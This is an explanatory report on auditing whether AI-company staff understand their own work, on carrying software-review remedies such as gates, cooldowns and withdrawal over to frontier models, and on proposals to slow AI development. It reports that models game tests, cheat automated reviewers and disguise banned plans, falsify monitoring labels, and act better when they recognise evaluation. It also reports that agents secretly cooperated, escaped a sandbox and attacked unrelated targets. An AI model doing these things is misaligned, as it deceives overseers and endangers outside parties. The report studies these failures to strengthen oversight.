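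Auditors follow the company's work and choose what to audit. They may pick a contribution at random, because it is important or new, or because it seems from the records that nobody reviewed it properly. They prepare without telling the staff responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to catch up.

At the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, staff answer questions much as students do when they defend a thesis. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect:

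- how the system works and why they designed it that way;
- what the code does and how it can fail;
- which decisions they made along the way;
- what the results were, including anything odd and what they did about it.

The staff need not explain what happens inside the model or why it behaves as it does, beyond what experts in general know.

If a team fails an audit, it stops developing the contribution under review, and the company pauses every release that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the contribution. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal. Work also goes on hold if the audit meeting does not take place in time, so a team can't avoid an audit by postponing it.

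### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share *p* of all contributions would fail, and auditors pick *n* of them at random. Each one has a 1 − *p* chance of passing, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of 25%, the chance of at least one failure in 17 audits is 1 − 0.75^17, or about 99%. With a failure rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give the first three rows of this table, and the last follows from the same formula.

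| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half of them, a failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17. How they choose contributions to audit also matters. Suppose one team in four understands none of its work and the others understand all of theirs. Auditing 17 contributions from across the company will almost certainly expose the problem, but auditing 17 from one randomly chosen team will expose it only a quarter of the time. Bodkin and colleagues suggest choosing some audits at random or spreading them across teams, which largely avoids this.

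### Cost and independence

The meetings themselves are cheap, at about 26 hours for 17 audits. Preparation costs more, because auditors need to be as expert as the company's own technical staff and must study the code and experiments. If two auditors each spent three days preparing for every audit, 17 audits a quarter would take 102 working days, less than the roughly 140 that METR put into its assessment of Anthropic. Ninety audits would take 540 days, or about eight full-time auditors. (The three days are invented, and the totals leave out the time auditors need to learn how the company works.)

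A company that spends billions on AI can afford eight auditors, but people with the right skills are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them too. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, according to Bot Mutiny. METR disclosed this and had a colleague check that person's work. Partway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and building more capable models. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

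Comprehension auditors would face the same pressures if the company chose them and could end their access. Bodkin and colleagues want outside auditors who rotate regularly and a review board, possibly a regulator, to hear appeals. But the company's leaders would enforce the pauses, and the auditors would monitor whether they did. This makes the audit a stronger check than an outside tester's warning, but outsiders would not control it.

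### What a sample can show about the rest

Finding one failure is enough to alert a company to a problem, but it does little about the other failures. If a company produces 1,000 contributions a quarter and 250 would fail an audit, 17 random audits will find about four of them. The other 246 stay in use unless the company responds by auditing many more contributions.

A clean result is only moderately reassuring. If all 17 contributions pass, the true failure rate could still be about 16%, since a company with that rate would pass 17 random audits about one time in 20. That would mean 160 contributions a quarter that nobody properly understood. If someone had sabotaged one contribution in 1,000, random audits would probably miss it, so auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

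Auditing a sample of the work might still improve the rest. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated systems more carefully. Staff who know their work could be audited at any time have a reason to read what their agents produce. This is probably the strongest argument for auditing a sample, but it holds only if audits are frequent enough for staff to expect one.

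Staff can also understand a system but misjudge whether it is safe. OpenAI's researchers might have been able to explain how they set up their training runs without foreseeing that agents would start to cooperate in secret, and an audit would not have required them to explain why the agents did so. The questions about odd results look more promising. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed the messages in May, and an auditor who asked how the company had responded might have learned that the people in charge of security did not know about them.

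## Which software remedies carry over to frontier AI

App stores and package registries have tried several ways to protect people from releases that nobody has had time to examine. The case for using the same methods on frontier models rests on four premises:

1. Harmful software reached users because releases outran review.
2. Some mechanisms reduced users' exposure without a matching increase in human work.
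3. Those mechanisms worked where people or software could recognise harm by inspecting the product, where someone found the harm before it had spread far, and where the publisher could contain or reverse the damage.
4. Frontier models meet these conditions well enough.

If all four are true, AI companies could keep releasing models at the present rate and make them safer without hiring testers at the same rate.

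### Was overload the cause?

Heavy workloads explain only some review failures. Code reviewers comment on a smaller share of changes when their workload rises, and Apple's reviewers had about 12 minutes per app. But some of the worst failures would have happened even without a backlog. None of OpenAI's required checks on the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. CrowdStrike's automated checker was built on the false assumption that a particular input existed. The Apple reviewers who approved a fake virus scanner didn't know that colleagues had rejected it twice. A better test or a shared record might have prevented these failures, but more time alone probably would not have.

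AI testing has the same mix of problems. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that "AI models are being deployed faster than their risks can be evaluated". The same sentence cites a lack of clear standards and rigorous evaluations as the cause, which extra days with a model do not provide.

### Did exposure fall without more staff?

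The second premise has better evidence. Developers publish 30,000 packages on npm every day. Spending 12 minutes on each would take 750 reviewers working eight hours a day, including weekends. The registry scans packages automatically and leaves only some cases to staff.

However, most of this evidence comes from reconstructing past attacks. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the harmful versions of Nx, debug and axios, but nobody has measured how many infections cooldowns have prevented since. GitHub has not published its scan's catch rate either. Some of the work has also moved to others, such as developers who now approve install scripts.

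### A few very large items

The main objection to the comparison is that stores must review thousands of small items, while AI testers have few models to review but can't examine each in enough depth. Anthropic and OpenAI together released seven major models between 9 June and 17 November 2026. Much of what stores do saves time by identifying items that don't need close review, but all seven of these models need it.

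Models are also harder to review in depth. A reviewer with enough time can read every line of a small package, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Testers instead try the model on a sample of tasks, and may miss the one that would reveal a danger. They also have few past examples to learn from. Researchers trained extension detectors on thousands of known malicious extensions, many of them near-copies of one another. Nobody has thousands of dangerous frontier models, and developers build each new model to do things that earlier ones could not.

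This objection seems right about the decision to release a whole model, but it is much weaker for the requests a hosted model answers and for the code changes and actions that AI agents produce inside a company. These items are small and frequent, and many resemble earlier ones, so software can screen them much as npm screens packages. The filters that block requests for help with biological weapons already screen requests this way.

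AI companies also have two advantages over stores. They can spend far more on each release. If 500 people, the number of reviewers Apple had at the time of the Epic trial, spent 20 working days on one model, it would receive 400,000 times as much attention as an app that gets 12 minutes. (Finding 500 people who know what to look for would be harder than paying them.)

The other advantage is that a developer can monitor how people use a model it hosts, ban users, limit access to vetted customers and replace the model for everyone, as long as it has not published the weights.

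### Gates and models that recognise tests

A gate holds back a release until it passes review, so it does not depend on finding harm quickly afterwards or on undoing it. That makes it the most suitable remedy when the harm would be severe or when a developer plans to publish the weights. But reviewers have to recognise the danger during the review.

Testing sometimes reveals problems in a frontier model. SecureBio took four days to find that GPT-6.2 Astra had stopped refusing certain requests, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what it had found. But reviewers can't rely on tests to reveal problems, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

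In a 9 September addition to GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The card also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded.

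UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, looks for sabotage by running simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to weaken safeguards or slip subtle bugs into monitoring tools. Souly, Kirk and colleagues report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they tested four frontier models this way and found no confirmed sabotage. But a model that recognised the simulation and behaved well for that reason would produce the same result as one that would never sabotage research.

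A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of real tasks, recognises a share *r* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers then see misbehaviour at the rate

*p* × (1 − *r*),

and they need about 3 / (*p* × (1 − *r*)) runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at all. For a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 real tasks, the results are as follows.

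| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour seen in testing | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100% | None | No number is enough |

Longer testing can compensate when a model recognises half its tests, but not when it recognises all of them. Malware that behaves harmlessly while a scanner runs it poses a similar problem, but a reviewer can still read the package's code. Testers can read a model's written reasoning, where OpenAI looks for metagaming, but this works only if the model writes such thoughts down.

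### What AI can do for safety work

Automated review can handle any number of requests or code changes if the harm resembles something the software has learned to recognise. Research suggests that AI systems that do safety work have a similar limit, in that they do well when someone has already defined the fault and built a test for it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to correct, including deception, sycophancy and inventing claims that a source does not support. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small open models. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and sharing their scores.

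The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so a developer who relies on a single test may get a model that has only learned to pass that test.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running a team of five agents for that long costs roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the chips, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

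Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. People submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest exaggerates how good the method is. But even a smaller advantage would be useful at that price.

A further experiment came closer to a frontier developer's real work. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on that same audit, so this is weaker evidence than a result on a hidden test. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of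 evaluations, because an agent could otherwise raise the score by making the model better at spotting the audit.

Monitoring caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. Others disguised a banned plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the study's reported methods came from a detected attempt. However, Opus 4.8 also confirmed the suspected cases, so the agents and their reviewer may have had the same blind spots.

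All of this work is repair rather than review, since people chose the faults and the benchmarks used to judge whether a repair had worked. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to work toward when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. The extension detectors had the same weakness when they missed most of the malware from a year outside their training data.

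### How well AI judges safety research

Someone also has to decide which dangers deserve a test and which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures part of this judgment in AI models. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored far apart and with high confidence. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal they preferred.

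The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on average and, with 92 pairs, between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20. Fable 5's score was therefore at the edge of what luck could explain, and it was the highest among the many models tested.

It did better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that models put too much weight on how directly a proposal answers its question, which could mislead them when both proposals answer the same one. That would be correctable, and Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap.

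General ability does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although they were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

The human benchmark is open to question too. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Choosing between research proposals is also quite different from deciding whether a model is safe. But *IdeaTaste* (2026) supports a similar conclusion by a different method. It compares over 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in four areas of computing went on to study. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest behind the others on expected chance of success and least behind on presentation. A hurried reviewer could easily overrate such proposals.

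*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated safety research could go wrong even if a solution exists and no AI system sabotages the work. Much of the work has no clear right answer, so agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The company would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe, which is worse than knowing that the review is unfinished.

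A capable model may also learn to please an automated reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes cases from July 2026 in which frontier models falsified labels used for monitoring AI. Automated review of AI therefore needs regular testing with planted faults that only people know about.

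### Waiting

A cooldown protects people who wait while others discover the problem. A business that builds on a hosted model could also wait by staying on the previous version for a few weeks, if the developer keeps it available. A business that did this in April 2025 would have avoided the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

But a cooldown protects users only from harm caused by their own use of a new release. If a criminal uses a new model to attack a hospital, keeping the hospital's own staff on the old one doesn't protect it. To guard against the most severe dangers, the developer has to delay the release for everyone.

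Anthropic has begun to do this on a small scale. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Staff may use the model for other work in that time, so they have a chance to see how it behaves. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

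As with npm packages, the wait has to last longer than it takes someone to find the harm. SecureBio's most serious finding would have come well within 14 days. The Hugging Face break-in is less encouraging, because 69 days passed between the agents' first message and OpenAI's discovery of their part in the attack. The comparison is rough, because those agents were working during training and testing, while Anthropic's wait starts after training.

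### Default-deny

npm can refuse install scripts by default because few packages need them. With AI, the easiest powers to withhold are outside the model, such as access to the internet or to a customer's files. The company can put its own software between the model and those systems and refuse any action that nobody has allowed. That software must have no gaps, however, and OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from an environment that was meant to prevent it.

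Withholding a model's knowledge is harder. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies a way to keep dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous uses, in separate modules of a language model. The developer can switch these modules on or off. If the separation is reliable, a user could not trick the model into revealing knowledge from a module that is switched off, and a developer might leave a module out of published weights.

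The developer would still have to identify the dangerous knowledge in advance. It would also need to make few exceptions, which may be difficult because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask for much of the same biology, and security teams look for the same software flaws as criminals. If thousands of honest customers need a module, someone has to vet them all, and the developer will have replaced a backlog of models awaiting review with a backlog of customers awaiting approval.

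### Withdrawal

Hosted models meet the condition that the publisher can reach every copy, but restoring an older model does not always undo the harm a newer one has done, such as giving a user instructions for a weapon.

A company can withdraw a software package without changing its other software, but if a flawed AI model has written code or training data for its successor, that work remains after the model is switched off. Anthropic would have to trace and re-examine the model's contributions, and it estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development in August. Records of which model produced each piece of work would make this possible. Without them, a company is likely to withdraw only the model and leave its contributions unexamined.

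### Slowing development

Developers can work more slowly so that fewer models arrive for review, which helps if reviewers can't speed up. This doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous model first.

Amodei (2026) called for this on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer, and that agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

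By "pacing", Amodei means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm this, not that training should stop. The essay proposes three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

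Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Amodei reported in November that it had begun working with such evaluators. This directly addresses the lack of depth, because people who already know a company's training methods and past incidents do not have to start from scratch with each model.

Amodei also addresses how to use the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly. This is a fair answer to the objection that more days with the same tests achieve little, provided companies use the time for new tests and repairs.

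Dario Amodei's rivals responded the same day. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would commit to one of the proposals, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026).

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful deal between competitors that would make the subscriptions worth less. Amodei had expected some legal difficulty and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

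According to a longer version of the report by Huamani (2026), the plaintiffs do not object if a company decides by itself to slow down. But the complaint cites a July statement by senior staff at several AI companies, who described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies may slow down only on their own, which is the way competition discourages most. A government could remove this difficulty by setting the same limit for everyone, since companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other.

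It is unclear whether the proposed delays are long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much later two milestones would arrive if developers waited before using each new AI model to work on its successors.

| Length of each wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
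|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the company applies the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

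Lifland welcomes the waits but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström calls the 14-day promise inadequate because the waits would add up to only 84 days over six more generations of models, a number Häggström considers optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems but complains that Amodei gives no argument for the claim that careful work can keep the risks of later systems very small.

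Amodei rejects calls for a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make such systems safe. If it takes a year or two, as Amodei hopes, delays of a few months would give reviewers a substantial part of the time they need. If it takes many years, those delays would let reviewers run more tests but not find out which tests are good enough.
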